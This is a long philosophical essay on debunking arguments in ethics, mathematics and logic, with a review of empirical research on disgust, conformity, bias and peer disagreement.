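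Someone who criticizes a belief for its effects needs evidence of those effects and a moral view about which ones are bad. A true belief can also do harm. If the council's survey had found that most of the poor in Helen's town were idle, employers might have used it as an excuse to turn away anyone who lived in the poorer streets. That risk would have been a reason for the council to take care over how it published the result, but not a reason for Helen to disbelieve it.

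## Whether debunking proves too much

Helen's discovery about the landlord gave her reason to distrust what she had read in his newspaper about the poor, but not the train times it printed, which he had no motive to change and which she could check at the station. Philosophers' debunking arguments are often harder to limit to their intended targets. Many of them target moral beliefs on the grounds that those beliefs lack something, such as a link to the facts. If beliefs about numbers, logic or tomorrow's sunrise lack the same thing, the argument undermines them too. It may even undermine the beliefs the debunker used as premises.

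### Numbers

Mathematics is the best-known test. Paul Benacerraf raised the problem in 1973 and Hartry Field reworked it in the 1980s, so philosophers call it the Benacerraf-Field problem. It concerns Platonism, the view that numbers are real objects that exist outside space and time, whatever anyone thinks about them. Take the belief that 29 is prime:

1. According to Platonism, this belief is about an abstract object, the number 29, which has no causes or effects.
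2. So the number had no influence on anyone's belief about it, and nobody's belief had any influence on the number.
3. If Platonists are right, mathematicians' beliefs about such objects are nevertheless nearly all true.
4. Nothing seems able to explain this match, so it would have to be a massive coincidence.
5. A Platonist who sees this should give up either her mathematical beliefs or Platonism.

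Benacerraf relied on the theory that knowing about something requires a causal connection to it. Field did without that theory and asked only for some explanation, causal or not, of why mathematicians are so often right. He thought that if no such explanation is possible even in principle, we have reason to doubt that mathematical objects exist.

A Platonist might answer that anyone can check whether 29 is prime by trying to divide it by smaller numbers. That explains why people who accept the rules of arithmetic agree about 29, but not why the rules themselves, such as the rule that every whole number has another after it, are true of objects that have never affected anybody.

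Korman describes a bolder reply, according to which there are so many abstract objects that any coherent mathematical theory is true of some of them. If people had developed a different arithmetic, they would have been right about different objects, so it is no coincidence that they are right about these. But a Platonist who says this has to explain how she knows that there are so many objects, since they didn't influence that belief either. The reply is also less useful in ethics. If people had thought they had a duty to kill their brothers, they would have been right about some other kind of duty, but they would still have had to decide whether to kill their brothers.

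Few people respond to the problem by doubting that 29 is prime. The argument is conditional, like Street's dilemma for moral realists, and those who find it convincing usually give up Platonism instead. A debunker willing to give up Platonism can treat numbers and values alike. One who wants to keep Platonism but reject moral realism has to find a difference between the two cases. She might say that evolution could easily have given us different moral beliefs but not different beliefs about arithmetic. That may be true, but she is then objecting that our moral beliefs could easily have been different, not that nothing connects them to the facts.

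### Logic, the future and trees

The same demand for a link causes trouble in logic. A debunker argues that if moral facts don't explain moral beliefs, those beliefs are unjustified, and that moral facts don't explain them. To conclude that moral beliefs are unjustified, she uses modus ponens, the rule that lets her infer Q from "if P, then Q" and P. Her education and the way human brains evolved seem enough to explain why she trusts this rule, whether or not it is valid. If that is a reason to stop using the rule, she can't draw her conclusion.

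Sonny, the example for beliefs about the future, believes that the sun will rise tomorrow, but tomorrow's sunrise can't cause his belief. Korman notes that a debunker could accept that such beliefs are unjustified, and that missing connections were central to Hume's original problem of induction. But she would also have to give up the theory of evolution, since biologists infer it from a limited number of fossils and living species. Most debunkers would rather weaken the requirement, for instance by letting a further fact explain both the belief and the sunrise. Korman points out that this also allows the moral realist's third-factor explanation. The debunker therefore needs a requirement that Sonny meets and the realist doesn't, and Korman and Locke's four repairs were attempts to find one.

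A debunking argument can be made even against our belief in trees. Some philosophers doubt that atoms arranged in the shape of a tree make up a single object. Whether or not the atoms do, the same light reaches our eyes and we have the same experience of a tree. Korman imagines people who think of a tree trunk and the dog sitting next to it as one object, a "trog". We seem to believe in trees but not trogs because of how biology or culture has led our minds to group things.

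### From trolleys to pain

Some debunkers avoid such general requirements and target particular moral intuitions. Suppose a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Most people think you may divert it onto a track where it will kill one person, but that you may not stop it by pushing a heavy man in front of it. Joshua Greene and Peter Singer explain the difference by evolution. Our ancestors could kill only at close quarters, so natural selection gave us a strong aversion to pushing people to their deaths but no special reaction to throwing switches. Greene and Singer conclude that the intuition against pushing does not support deontology, the view that some acts are wrong even when they have the best results. They favour utilitarianism, the view that people should produce as much well-being as possible.

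Kahane argues that evolutionary debunking casts doubt on more than its utilitarian proponents want it to. Greene asks whether we can comfortably ignore distant children in need when only an accident of evolution makes us insensitive to them. Kahane replies that an egoist can likewise ask whether she must make sacrifices for others when only an accident of evolution makes her sensitive to anyone. But the argument threatens egoism too, because evolution favours animals that care most about themselves. Evolution also explains why we think pain is bad and pleasure is good, and without those beliefs a utilitarian no longer knows what to maximize.

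Singer answers that evolution would have made us care about our relatives and people who return favours, but not about strangers, so impartial concern must come from reason. Kahane compares this to a man who wants to spend all his time counting the blades of grass in his own yard. Someone tells him that his yard isn't special, and that if he counts any grass he should count all the grass in the world. If counting grass is pointless, counting all of it is no better. Likewise, if evolution discredits our concern for our relatives, we can't justify that concern by extending it to everyone.

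The grass example is a little too easy, because we already know that counting grass is pointless. A debunking argument would show only that we have no justification for thinking our relatives matter, not that they don't. But Kahane needs only this weaker point, because reasoning that starts from an unjustified belief doesn't usually end in a justified one.

Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek later used evolution to argue against egoism and against giving special weight to one's own family, but they exempted the principle that each person's good matters equally. Kahane (2014) replies in *Evolution and impartiality* that if their argument works, we must also give up the conviction that suffering is bad, and that if we can defend that conviction, their argument against partiality fails.

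Kahane doesn't claim that evolution explains every value, which would be implausible given how much values differ between cultures and periods. He allows that we might lower our confidence in each belief according to how much evolution influenced it. He expects the resulting views to be very unlike utilitarianism, and perhaps closer to Nietzsche's.

### The selective debunker's reply

Cosker-Rowland (2019), in *Local Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, defends selective debunking by requiring less of the debunker. The debunker needs good reason to think that the judgments she rejects came from a process that doesn't track moral truth. She can keep other judgments as long as she has no good reason to think the same of them, and she doesn't have to show that they came from a reliable process.

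Cosker-Rowland's account answers two objections. Folke Tersman had argued that someone can always find a possible debunking explanation for the intuitions the debunker favours as well. For instance, perhaps utilitarians care about strangers because of Europe's Christian past. But a possible explanation shows only that error is possible, not probable. Regina Rini had argued that debunkers must show that their belief about which processes are unreliable itself came from a reliable process, then show the same about their belief that it did, and so on for ever. On Cosker-Rowland's account, they need to do this only if something gives them reason to suspect the first belief.

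Cosker-Rowland also sorts judgments by how people reached them rather than by what they are about. In the priming experiment, you should lose confidence in pet therapy once the experimenters email you, but a nurse who read the same data at work and never saw the video need not. So a utilitarian might keep her concern for strangers if she reached it differently from her concern for her family.

Cosker-Rowland's example of a view that survives debunking is internalism about reasons, which holds that you have reason to do something only if it serves some desire or aim of yours. On this view, if you don't enjoy classical music and going to a concert would serve no other purpose for you, you have no reason to go. Internalists usually accept the view because of arguments, such as those about what we can sensibly say when we advise someone. There is no obvious reason why natural selection would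 have made people find those arguments appealing.

I think this shows that selective debunking is possible in ethics, but it doesn't rescue Singer's and Greene's arguments. We have some reason to suspect that evolution produced the belief that pain is bad, and Cosker-Rowland is willing to grant that Singer's own version of the argument undermines itself. We can also easily lack good reason to suspect a belief because nobody has investigated it. Psychologists have studied reactions to trolleys much more than they have studied why some philosophers find internalism attractive.

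### Vavova's dilemma

Vavova, in *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*, thinks that the argument against all moral beliefs fails for a different reason. She reconstructs it roughly as follows:

1. Evolution influenced our moral beliefs.
2. Evolution favours beliefs that help us survive and reproduce, whether or not they are morally true.
3. The true moral beliefs and the useful ones come apart.
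4. So a process that is bad at producing true moral beliefs influenced ours.
5. So our moral beliefs are likely to be mistaken.

She calls the third step "Gap". Without it, the argument would work just as well against our beliefs about tables and tigers, which evolution also favoured because they were useful. Those beliefs are fine because useful beliefs about tables and tigers are mostly true. Gap is plausible because morality doesn't seem to be only about reproduction. For example, nobody has a duty to have as many babies as possible. But this example is itself a moral belief, the kind of belief the argument is meant to cast doubt on.

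Vavova then asks whether we may use moral beliefs in judging the argument. If we may, we can say that pain is bad and survival is good. Evolution inclined us to believe both, so it led us to some important truths, and we can use these to check our other moral beliefs for mistakes. If we may not, we can't say what morality is about, or even that it is about more than reproduction. We then can't tell whether the useful beliefs are the true ones, so we have no evidence that we have gone wrong. Either way, the argument gives us no reason to abandon morality.

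Vavova doesn't claim to have shown that our moral beliefs are reliable. She concludes that we need some beliefs about a subject to learn that we are probably mistaken about it. In *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, she makes a related point about the senses, which nobody can check without using some of them. If we set aside everything we learned through the senses, we also set aside the theory of evolution, which scientists learned about through observation. Debunkers who demand that kind of independent support for a whole subject therefore have no use for their evolutionary evidence, since they could make the same demand without it.

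The second half of the dilemma seems too strong. Suppose you learn that someone gave you a moral code chosen by a roulette wheel, with a different code in each slot, and that the codes conflict. Even if you set aside all your moral views, you could see that the wheel was unlikely to pick the right code. So evidence that a process was close to random can count against moral beliefs without relying on any of them. Darwin's remark about people who live like hive-bees suggests that evolution might be such a process. But evolution doesn't pick at random. It gave the people in his example a conscience that suited their way of life, and we can't say whether a conscience ought to do that without relying on moral beliefs. The dilemma therefore works well against a debunker who says only that evolution selects for survival, and less well against one who can show that evolution was no more likely than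 a random choice to produce the right moral beliefs.

### Arguments that undermine themselves

Some debunking arguments seem to discredit the person who makes them. Alvin Plantinga tried to turn this against naturalists, who believe that there is no God or anything like God. In outline, his argument is:

1. Natural selection acts on what animals do, not directly on what they believe.
2. False beliefs can produce useful behaviour. A man who wants to stroke a tiger, and thinks the best way to do it is to run away from it, will survive.
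3. So if naturalism and evolutionary theory are both true, the probability that our minds are reliable is low, or at least we can't say that it is high.
4. Anyone who accepts all this has a reason to distrust every belief she has, including her belief in naturalism and in evolution.

Plantinga does not reject evolution. He thinks it makes sense to trust an evolved mind if God guided the process, and that naturalists can't appeal to such guidance.

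The third step is the weak one. A false belief could easily make a man run from one tiger, but he would need a new lucky mistake for every danger he met. Wilkins and Griffiths's argument that forming true beliefs is one way to survive applies here. Korman gives a more realistic example of useful error. We see the space between ourselves and the wall as empty, when it is full of air. This does no harm because what looks empty to us is generally free of solids and liquids, so we know where we can walk. But Plantinga needs much more error than this, since people who make such mistakes are still right about where the walls are.

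A naturalist could also point to planes that fly and vaccines that work as evidence that human minds are fairly reliable. Plantinga would object that she is using her mind to assess her mind. But anyone who follows his argument does the same, as does someone who concludes that God made her mind trustworthy. His best reply is that the believer, unlike the naturalist, holds no view that makes her own reliability improbable. That difference is real if the third step is true, so the naturalist does better to reject that step than to accuse Plantinga of circularity.

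Joel Pust and several other philosophers have made a different charge, that explanatory requirements fail their own test. Korman sets it out for the rule that you should give up a belief if you think the fact it is about doesn't explain why you hold it. Someone who accepts this rule should probably conclude that its truth doesn't explain why she accepts it, because it is an abstract claim about what people ought to believe, and debunkers usually say that such claims explain nothing. So by her own rule she should give it up. Korman points out that this shows only that certain debunkers can't use the rule, not that it is false. People who think that our attitudes make such rules correct can consistently use a version that allows our attitudes to explain the facts.

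Bourget and Mendelovici say that belief in any special rule about where beliefs come from can itself be debunked, because their probabilistic test already deals with all the cases. We would presumably find examples like the hypnotist just as convincing if there were no such rule.

Debunkers learned their own principles somewhere too, and Mannheim made much the same point to Marxists who explained everyone's ideas but their own. Suppose a survey found that most philosophers who accept the independence requirement, and most who reject it, had a supervisor who agreed with them. If the debunkers' rule were to give up every belief that a teacher influenced, they would have to give up the rule itself. Vavova's principle avoids this problem because it requires people to become less confident only as far as the evidence of error goes. The survey might still give debunkers some reason to trust the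 independence requirement less. They should then also be less sure of any conclusion they had used it to reach, so G. A. Cohen might regain a little of his confidence about Quine.

### Where doubt can stop

Vavova compares the realist who insists that pain is bad to a patient whose optometrist has warned him about his colour vision. The patient points at a chair and says he can't be colour-blind, because the chair is blue and looks blue to him. This is a bad reply, but the warning doesn't make him doubt everything he sees.

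Suppose the optometrist finds that one type of light-sensitive cell is missing from the patient's eyes, so that some reds and greens look the same to him. This is a specific mechanism, and it affects some of his beliefs much more than others. He should distrust his eyes when he sorts red wool from green, but not when he judges the shape of a chair. He can also check the suspect beliefs against a standard outside them, because an instrument can measure the light each piece of wool reflects and display the result as a number. Finally, he has reason to think the fault in his eyes hasn't affected that standard, because he can read black numbers on a white screen as well as anyone.

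The Benacerraf-Field problem doesn't identify a process that gets some sums wrong and others right, and nobody can check arithmetic as a whole without using arithmetic. By contrast, someone who learns that her calculator drops the last digit of long numbers knows which answers to distrust and can redo them on paper.

Greene and Singer do name a mechanism, the aversion to violence at close quarters, but they judge it by its results for people's well-being, and evolution has influenced that standard too. A debunker can do better in some moral cases. In one hypothetical case, a doctor decides which patients get a scarce drug. Researchers show her the files of 100 patients twice, some months apart, with a smiling photograph one time and a solemn one the other. For 30 of the patients, she approves the drug when she sees the smiling photograph and refuses it when she sees the solemn one. We can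 tell that at least 30 of her 200 decisions are wrong without knowing who deserves the drug.

The researchers rely on one moral belief, that a patient's expression in a photograph doesn't affect what the patient is owed. But the doctor almost certainly shares that belief, and a bias toward smiling faces is unlikely to have produced it. She has good reason to distrust her decisions about the drug and to ask for files without photographs, but no reason yet to doubt that illness is bad or that she ought to treat it.

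## Evidence on what causes beliefs and how people react to learning it

The researchers could tell that the photographs affected the doctor's decisions because they changed only the photographs. People who make debunking arguments rarely have evidence this good. Their causal premise, the claim about what produced the belief, is an ordinary empirical claim, and it can turn out to be false or much weaker than it first seemed.

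### Upbringing

Nobody can assign children to homes at random, so most of the evidence about upbringing is correlational. Suppose a survey confirmed G. A. Cohen's impression of Oxford and Harvard and found (to invent some numbers) that 80% of Oxford's graduates accept the analytic/synthetic distinction and 30% of Harvard's do. The gap might come from the teachers' influence or the students' choice of department, but one department might also have taught the arguments better and so led its graduates towards the truth. Questioning the same students on arrival and again when they left would show how much of the gap was there from the start, but not whether their teachers had swayed them or taught them well.

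Families are harder to study because parents pass on genes as well as opinions. To separate the two, researchers often compare twins. Identical twins have virtually the same genes, while fraternal twins share on average about half of the genes that vary between people, and both kinds usually grow up together. Suppose that scores on a politics questionnaire correlate at 0.6 between identical twins and 0.4 between fraternal twins (again, invented numbers). The simplest calculation doubles the difference and attributes 40% of the variation in scores to genes. It attributes another 20% to the twins' shared home and the remaining 40% to their separate experiences and measurement error. This calculation assumes that people don't treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect their politics.

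These percentages describe differences between people. If a dictator brainwashed a whole population into the same opinion, there would be no differences to explain, and a twin study would find no effect of upbringing. A large effect, however, can come from a reliable process. Suppose half the parents in a town teach their children that smoking causes cancer and the other half teach that it doesn't. The children's beliefs will depend heavily on their upbringing, but the first group of parents may have learned what they teach from doctors who had studied the evidence. To debunk a belief, one has to know how the parents came by what they taught, and whether they would have taught it even if it were false.

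The same is true of counts of how many people keep the religion they grew up in. Some who stay will have examined its claims carefully, and some who leave will have left to please a spouse.

### Disgust

Emotions are easier to study because experimenters can produce them. In 2011 Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz gave 57 people a drink of water, fruit punch or Swedish Bitters, a bitter herbal digestive. The participants then rated how wrong six acts were, on a scale from 0 to 100. The acts included a man cooking and eating his dead dog, a lawyer looking for clients in a hospital emergency room, and shoplifting. Those who had drunk the bitters judged the acts more harshly. The effect size *d*, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores, was 1.09 compared with water and 1.22 compared with punch. Both effects are very large. The taste of a drink has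 no bearing on whether shoplifting is wrong, so the result, if sound, would be a clear example of an irrelevant influence on moral judgment.

The finding that a bitter drink makes moral judgments harsher has not held up well. *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment* (Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues, 2020) combined 11 replications from the United States and Europe, with 1,137 participants. The effects were smaller than in the original, some went in the opposite direction, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero. One further analysis found harsher judgments after the bitters than after water, but no such difference between the bitters and punch, which is odd if disgust was responsible. The original experiment had also suggested that conservatives were especially susceptible, but it included only 19 of them. The replications included 142 and did not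 find this.

Other ways of inducing disgust have done little better. Landy and Goodwin's 2015 meta-analysis pooled 50 published and unpublished studies and found an average effect of only 0.11. Ghelfi and colleagues note that this fell to −0.01 after a correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results. A newer meta-analysis, *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality* (Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini, 2025), found a larger average effect of 0.40 across 101 studies. However, it included only peer-reviewed publications, and 49 of the studies were correlational, so they did not induce disgust.

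There is better evidence that people who are easily disgusted tend to make stricter moral judgments. In *Specificity Versus Generality*, Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023) put the correlation at 0.23, using data on 72,443 people. Differences in how easily people are disgusted would therefore account for about 5% of the variation in moral judgment. The correlation doesn't show whether either trait causes the other, and a strict upbringing might cause both.

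Even if the effect of 0.11 is real, it would not debunk much. If ratings typically vary by about 20 points, an effect of that size moves them by about 2. Someone who rates eating the dog at 70 instead of 68 thinks it wrong either way, and the drink does not explain why. A critic who says "you only think that's wrong because it disgusts you" usually means disgust at the act itself, which these experiments were not designed to test. So debunking selected moral intuitions by tracing them to disgust requires different evidence.

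### Group pressure

Findings on social pressure have replicated better. In the 1950s, Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched a reference line after they had heard several of his assistants, posing as participants, give the same wrong answer. His 123 real participants followed the group in 36.8% of these trials. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) reports that a later meta-analysis of 44 close replications found an average of 25%.

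Franzen and Mader repeated the experiment with 210 people recruited on the campus of the University of Bern. Each sat in a row with five assistants and answered fifth. The assistants gave a wrong answer in six of the ten trials, and the participants then gave a wrong answer 33% of the time. When the assistants were right, the participants made almost no mistakes. Franzen and Mader promised about half the participants one Swiss franc for each correct answer, and these participants had an error rate of 25%.

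Group pressure changed what participants said, but it is less clear that it changed what they believed. They answered aloud in front of the group and made fewer errors when money was at stake, which suggests that some of them could see the right answer but preferred not to say it. This matters because debunking arguments depend on claims about why people believe something, not why they say it.

Following a group isn't always a mistake, either. Franzen and Mader describe a 1996 experiment by Baron and colleagues in which 90 people tried to identify figures they had seen, alongside two assistants who gave wrong answers. The prospect of a reward cut conformity by about half, to 15%, when the task was easy, but increased it when the task was hard. The sample was small, but this is what we would expect if people who badly wanted to be right were treating the others' answers as evidence. In ordinary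 life other people's answers often are evidence, because those people usually haven't agreed to give wrong ones.

Franzen and Mader also asked five yes-or-no questions about politics, after the assistants had all said yes or all said no. When asked whether trade unions should have more power, 72% of participants said yes if the assistants had said yes, and 29% did if the assistants had said no. The average gap over the five questions was 38 percentage points. This is a large effect for political opinions, although Franzen and Mader point out that the students may seldom have thought about these questions. We can infer little from it about convictions that someone has held and defended for years.

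Some experiments let group members argue with each other, which makes it harder to tell why they change their minds. Mallinson and Hatemi (2018), in *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change*, studied opinions on a local political issue. Franzen and Mader report that, in this study, 38% of participants changed their minds after a face-to-face discussion, compared with 8% of those who only received written information against their view. The study had only 58 participants, and a discussion supplies reasons as well as pressure, so some of them may have changed their minds because they heard a good argument, which is not an irrelevant influence.

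### What makes an explanation sound debunking

In *When and why people think beliefs are “debunked” by scientific explanations*, Plunkett, Buchak and Lombrozo (2020) ran five experiments on how people interpret causal explanations of beliefs. The participants were adults in the United States recruited online.

In the first, 173 participants read about Michael, who holds some belief, such as that there is a God, that germs cause disease or that killing an innocent person is wrong. A brain scan shows activity in a certain region when he expresses it. Participants then said how his confidence should change, on a scale from −3 to 3, where positive numbers meant more confidence. The average answer was 1.36 among those told that activity in this region usually accompanies true beliefs, and −0.40 among those told that it usually accompanies false ones. Even the second group did not think Michael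 should lose confidence in his moral beliefs. A third group learned only that the region is active when people have beliefs on that subject. This should make no difference to his confidence, but their average was 0.83.

Plunkett and colleagues suspected that these people had taken the news to mean that Michael's brain was working normally. In the second experiment, they told 107 participants whether the activity was normal or abnormal, and that activity in the region had no connection with whether a belief was true. Participants still thought normal activity should make Michael more confident (0.75), while abnormal activity made no reliable difference (−0.06).

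The third experiment, with 258 participants, extended this to explanations from genetics, cognitive psychology and child development. For example, some participants read that people who share Michael's belief are more likely to have had an attachment disorder in childhood. Normal causes again supported the belief (0.34), and abnormal ones had no reliable effect (−0.17). Participants also said how they would revise their own beliefs. Their confidence increased more when their own view had a normal explanation rather than an abnormal one, and when the opposite view had an abnormal explanation rather than a normal one.

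"Normal" can mean common or working properly. The fourth experiment, with 196 participants, separated these two meanings using belief in God. Some participants read that a pattern of brain activity showed a system "doing what it evolved to do", and others that it showed a defect. Independently, some read that the pattern was common and others that it was rare. Proper functioning raised the recommended confidence (0.39) and a defect lowered it (−0.45), but whether the pattern was common or rare made no difference.

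Participants treated an explanation of a belief as undermining it when they were told that the process behind it tends to produce false beliefs or, less consistently, when the explanation implied that something had gone wrong with the believer. A mention of the brain or an unusual cause was not enough by itself.

The first of these reactions is reasonable, and could be justified under any of the theories of debunking. The second is much more doubtful, because a mind can work exactly as it evolved to and still often be wrong, as when an animal runs from every rustle in the grass. People who judge by proper functioning would also misunderstand Joyce's and Street's arguments, which don't depend on our moral sense being broken. Wilkins and Griffiths's defence of evolved minds gives the participants some support, but little for beliefs about God, the subject of the fourth experiment. The reaction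 is even harder to justify in the second experiment, where participants had read that the brain activity was unconnected with the truth.

Plunkett and colleagues excluded about half of the participants in the third and fourth experiments, mostly for failing questions about what they had read, though the main results were the same with everyone included. The researchers did not test explanations that appeal to wishful thinking or natural selection, which philosophers argue about most.

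### Bias in others and in oneself

The fifth experiment tested for motivated reactions. Its 539 participants read about an imaginary discovery that linked either belief in God or atheism to normal or abnormal brain activity. They then said, among other things, whether schools should teach the finding and whether someone ought to replicate it first. Atheists were more sceptical when the discovery linked atheism to abnormal rather than normal activity, and when it linked belief in God to normal rather than abnormal activity. Believers were more sceptical than atheists of all the discoveries, but whether the brain activity was normal made no significant difference to their scepticism.

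A related habit is the bias blind spot, people's tendency to see bias more readily in others than in themselves. Wang and Jeon (2020), in *Bias in bias recognition*, found it across demographic groups in two large studies. It was strongest among people who firmly believed that such biases exist, so knowing about bias is evidently not enough to make people look for it in themselves. Elashi and Mills (2015), in *Developing the Bias Blind Spot*, tested 88 children aged 7 to 10 and found that they already rated themselves as less likely than another child to commit various biases.

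Scientific training doesn't seem to stop people from thinking they are less biased than their peers. Scientists surveyed in *Biases in ecological research* thought their own studies were at much lower risk of bias than other studies in their field, and the gap was twice as large among senior scientists as among early-career ones. Any one of them may have been right, but if the respondents were typical of their field, their studies would on average be about as biased as the field's, so as a group they were wrong.

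In a third study, Wang and Jeon asked people to predict their own thoughts and behaviour and other people's at the same time, and the gap disappeared. The estimates may still have been inaccurate, since people could be equally wrong about everyone. But the result suggests that anyone about to attribute a belief to bias could guard against this gap by also estimating their own bias on the question.

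### Attacks on a scientist's motives

Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, measured how challenging a scientist instead of the science affects people's attitudes to the scientist's claims. Participants read unfamiliar or invented claims, each attributed to a named researcher. One was that a chemical in a foot powder reduces the risk of some cancers. Half the claims came with a further sentence, for instance that the study had no control group or that the researcher had been a paid consultant for the powder's manufacturer. The table shows how much each kind of sentence changed attitudes on a 6-point scale, compared with the claim alone.

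| Added information | 439 students | 199 adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study has a flaw | −0.63 | −0.57 |
| The scientist faked data for this study | −0.70 | −0.67 |
| The scientist faked data in earlier work | −0.79 | −0.93 |
| The scientist has a financial interest | −0.59 | −0.83 |
| The scientist's degree is from a university with low standards | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| Colleagues consider the scientist sloppy | −0.15 | −0.12 |

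The first four effects did not differ reliably from each other, and the last two did not differ reliably from zero. So a financial interest did about as much damage as a flaw in the research or fraud.

Barnes and colleagues say they measured what influences people, not what should. Some of the reaction is defensible, because the participants had only the scientist's word for the claim, and a consulting fee is a reason to trust it less. Ignoring sloppiness is harder to defend, because a careless researcher's results are unreliable even if her motives are good. It is also hard to see why a fee should count against a claim as much as faked data, since many paid consultants report their results honestly.

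The experiment doesn't show whether people treated the fee as an undercutting defeater or as a reason to think the claim false. Distinguishing the two would require knowing what people thought of the claim before any scientist had endorsed it, but Barnes and colleagues always presented it with an endorsement. The experiment also doesn't show that people would give up a claim with plenty of other evidence behind it, such as that smoking is harmful, if they learned something discreditable about one of its supporters.

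People who object to a claim can also have a motive. In *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues (2025) showed people 16 short news articles in which one scientist made a claim and another called it debatable. In half of them, the objector had a vested interest, such as a job with a company that the finding would hurt. Such an objection should lower readers' confidence in the claim less, because the objector has a reason to object whatever the facts. The 105 students in the first experiment discounted these objections slightly, rating their belief in the claim at 6.06 out of 10 when the objector had a vested interest and 5.67 otherwise. Two online samples, of 110 and 105 people, showed no such effect.

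Some readers may not have noticed the interest, which the articles mentioned only in passing. But the last sample rated the objector as less trustworthy when he had an interest (3.96 out of 10, compared with 4.95), and still gave his objection just as much weight. All three samples gave an objection less weight when the objector was speaking outside his own field.

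## Discounting a peer who disagrees

A scientist's vested interest is an obvious reason to give his objection less weight. It is harder to know how to respond when an epistemic peer disagrees with you, someone as well informed as you are and as likely to judge the question correctly. You could conciliate, by moving your confidence towards hers, or remain steadfast, by keeping yours roughly where it was. A debunking explanation of her view might justify remaining steadfast if it showed that she isn't your peer on this question.

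### Conciliating and remaining steadfast

The usual example in favour of conciliating is Christensen's story about a restaurant bill, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on disagreement. Some friends agree to add a 20% tip and split the total evenly. One of them calculates in his head that each person owes $43. Another, who has been right about such sums just as often, gets $45, and neither is unusually tired or drunk. It seems both should become about equally confident in the two answers. They should split the difference in their confidence, but they shouldn't settle on $44, since nothing suggests that each person owes that amount.

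Kelly (2006), who defends a steadfast view, admits that he firmly holds some controversial beliefs although he can't dismiss everyone who rejects them as unintelligent, thoughtless or ignorant of the data. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, calls Kelly's position the right-reasons view. It holds that if the shared evidence supports your conclusion and you have judged it correctly, your peer's mistake gives you little or no reason to revise your belief. Vavova notes that Kelly later backed away from this early view. Another steadfast position lets you give your own judgment extra weight simply because it is yours.

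Elga argues against both positions with an example in which you and a friend, whom you consider as good a judge as yourself, watch many races between two horses and never learn which horse won. Suppose you could reasonably be 70% confident that you are right whenever the two of you disagree. After 100 disagreements, you should expect to have been right in about 70 of them. You would then have evidence that you are the better judge, just from comparing your friend's answers with your own. Elga finds this absurd, even if you really are the better judge. A defender of the right-reasons view could reply that the better judge was responding to what actually happened in the races. But the better judge has no way to tell that she is the better one, and her friend could reason in the same way.

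Elga concludes that your confidence in your answer should equal the chance you would give yourself of being right in a disagreement like this one if you set aside your reasoning about the disputed question. If you are already convinced that global warming is happening, you might say there is a 95% chance that an equally well-informed friend who denied it would be wrong, but that figure mostly reflects how convinced you already are.

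The circumstances of a disagreement can justify discounting a peer. Christensen imagines that you do an easy sum, check it several times with a pencil and a calculator, and get 17. Your friend, who seems to have been just as careful, announces 13. Two people who had both done all that would almost never disagree, so one of you is probably joking or badly confused. You know you aren't joking and don't feel confused, so you can stay confident. This reasoning doesn't depend on whether 17 is the right answer.

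Ballantyne (2015) observes in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* that philosophers on both sides of the debate also allow people to discount a peer whom they have good reason to think biased.

### Two judges

In an invented example, Ada and Ben interview trainee pilots and predict whether each will pass the final exam. About half the trainees pass. Ada and Ben are each right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Ada says one trainee will pass, and Ben says he won't. The chance that Ada is right and Ben is wrong is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and the chance of the reverse is also 0.16, so both should give the trainee a 0.5 probability of passing.

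Then Ada learns that Ben knows the trainee's family, and that in such cases he is right only 60% of the time. The chance that she is right and he is wrong is now 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, and the chance that he is right and she is wrong is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. Her confidence in her own answer should be 0.32 ÷ 0.44, or about 0.73. If she also knows the family, and this lowers her accuracy to 60% too, both products are 0.24 and her confidence should return to 0.5.

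| Ada is right | Ben is right | Ada's confidence in her answer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 80% of the time | 0.50 |
| 80% | 60% | 0.73 |
| 80% | 50% | 0.80 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.50 |

Even if Ada learned that Ben was only guessing, she would go back to 0.8, the confidence she had before she heard from him, and no higher. The driver who learns that her fuel gauge is stuck likewise goes back to what she believed before she read it.

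These figures are based on the assumption that Ben is wrong equally often in both directions, but many biases cause more errors in one direction than the other. In another of Christensen's examples, which Ballantyne discusses, you are at a contest for young musicians and think that Kirsten played much better than Aksel. The man beside you thinks the opposite, and then you learn that he is Aksel's father.

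Suppose that Kirsten and Aksel were equally likely to be the better player and that you are right 80% of the time. The father prefers Aksel 95% of the time when Aksel is better and 75% of the time when Kirsten is, so overall he is right 60% of the time, like Ben. His preference for Aksel should leave you about 76% confident that Kirsten was better. If he had preferred Kirsten, you should have been about 95% confident, slightly more than if an unbiased judge as good as you had agreed with you. So a known bias is a reason to discount someone's judgment when it fits the bias, but not when it goes against it.

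### When a discount is legitimate

Ada's discount was legitimate because it met these conditions:

- Her evidence of Ben's bias did not rest on her view of the disputed question.
- It concerned Ben himself and this kind of judgment.
- She looked for the same bias in herself as carefully as she looked for it in him.

Ballantyne examines several ways of arguing that an opponent is biased. The worst is what he calls dogmatic dismissal. For example, Ada might reason that the trainee will pass, so Ben is wrong, and since Ben is able and well informed, he must be biased. If this were good reasoning, she could use it against anyone, including much better judges than she is.

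It is easy to reason like this without noticing. Hilary Putnam and Robert Nozick argued about politics patiently and at length but never agreed. Putnam wrote that certain emotions and judgments had kept Nozick from seeing things that Putnam could see. Putnam may have been right, but this could justify discounting Nozick's political opinions only if he had evidence for it other than those opinions.

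Ballantyne allows one argument that starts from the disputed evidence. Some members of the Flat Earth Society know about the photographs from space and still think that the earth is flat. If the evidence leaves no reasonable doubt, their failure to respond to it suggests bias. Someone who accepts the independence requirement can reach the same verdict by noting that astronomers and navigators, who have good records on related questions, reject the society's claim. Ballantyne thinks that the argument from the disputed evidence has limited use, because the evidence in most serious disputes is not so overwhelming.

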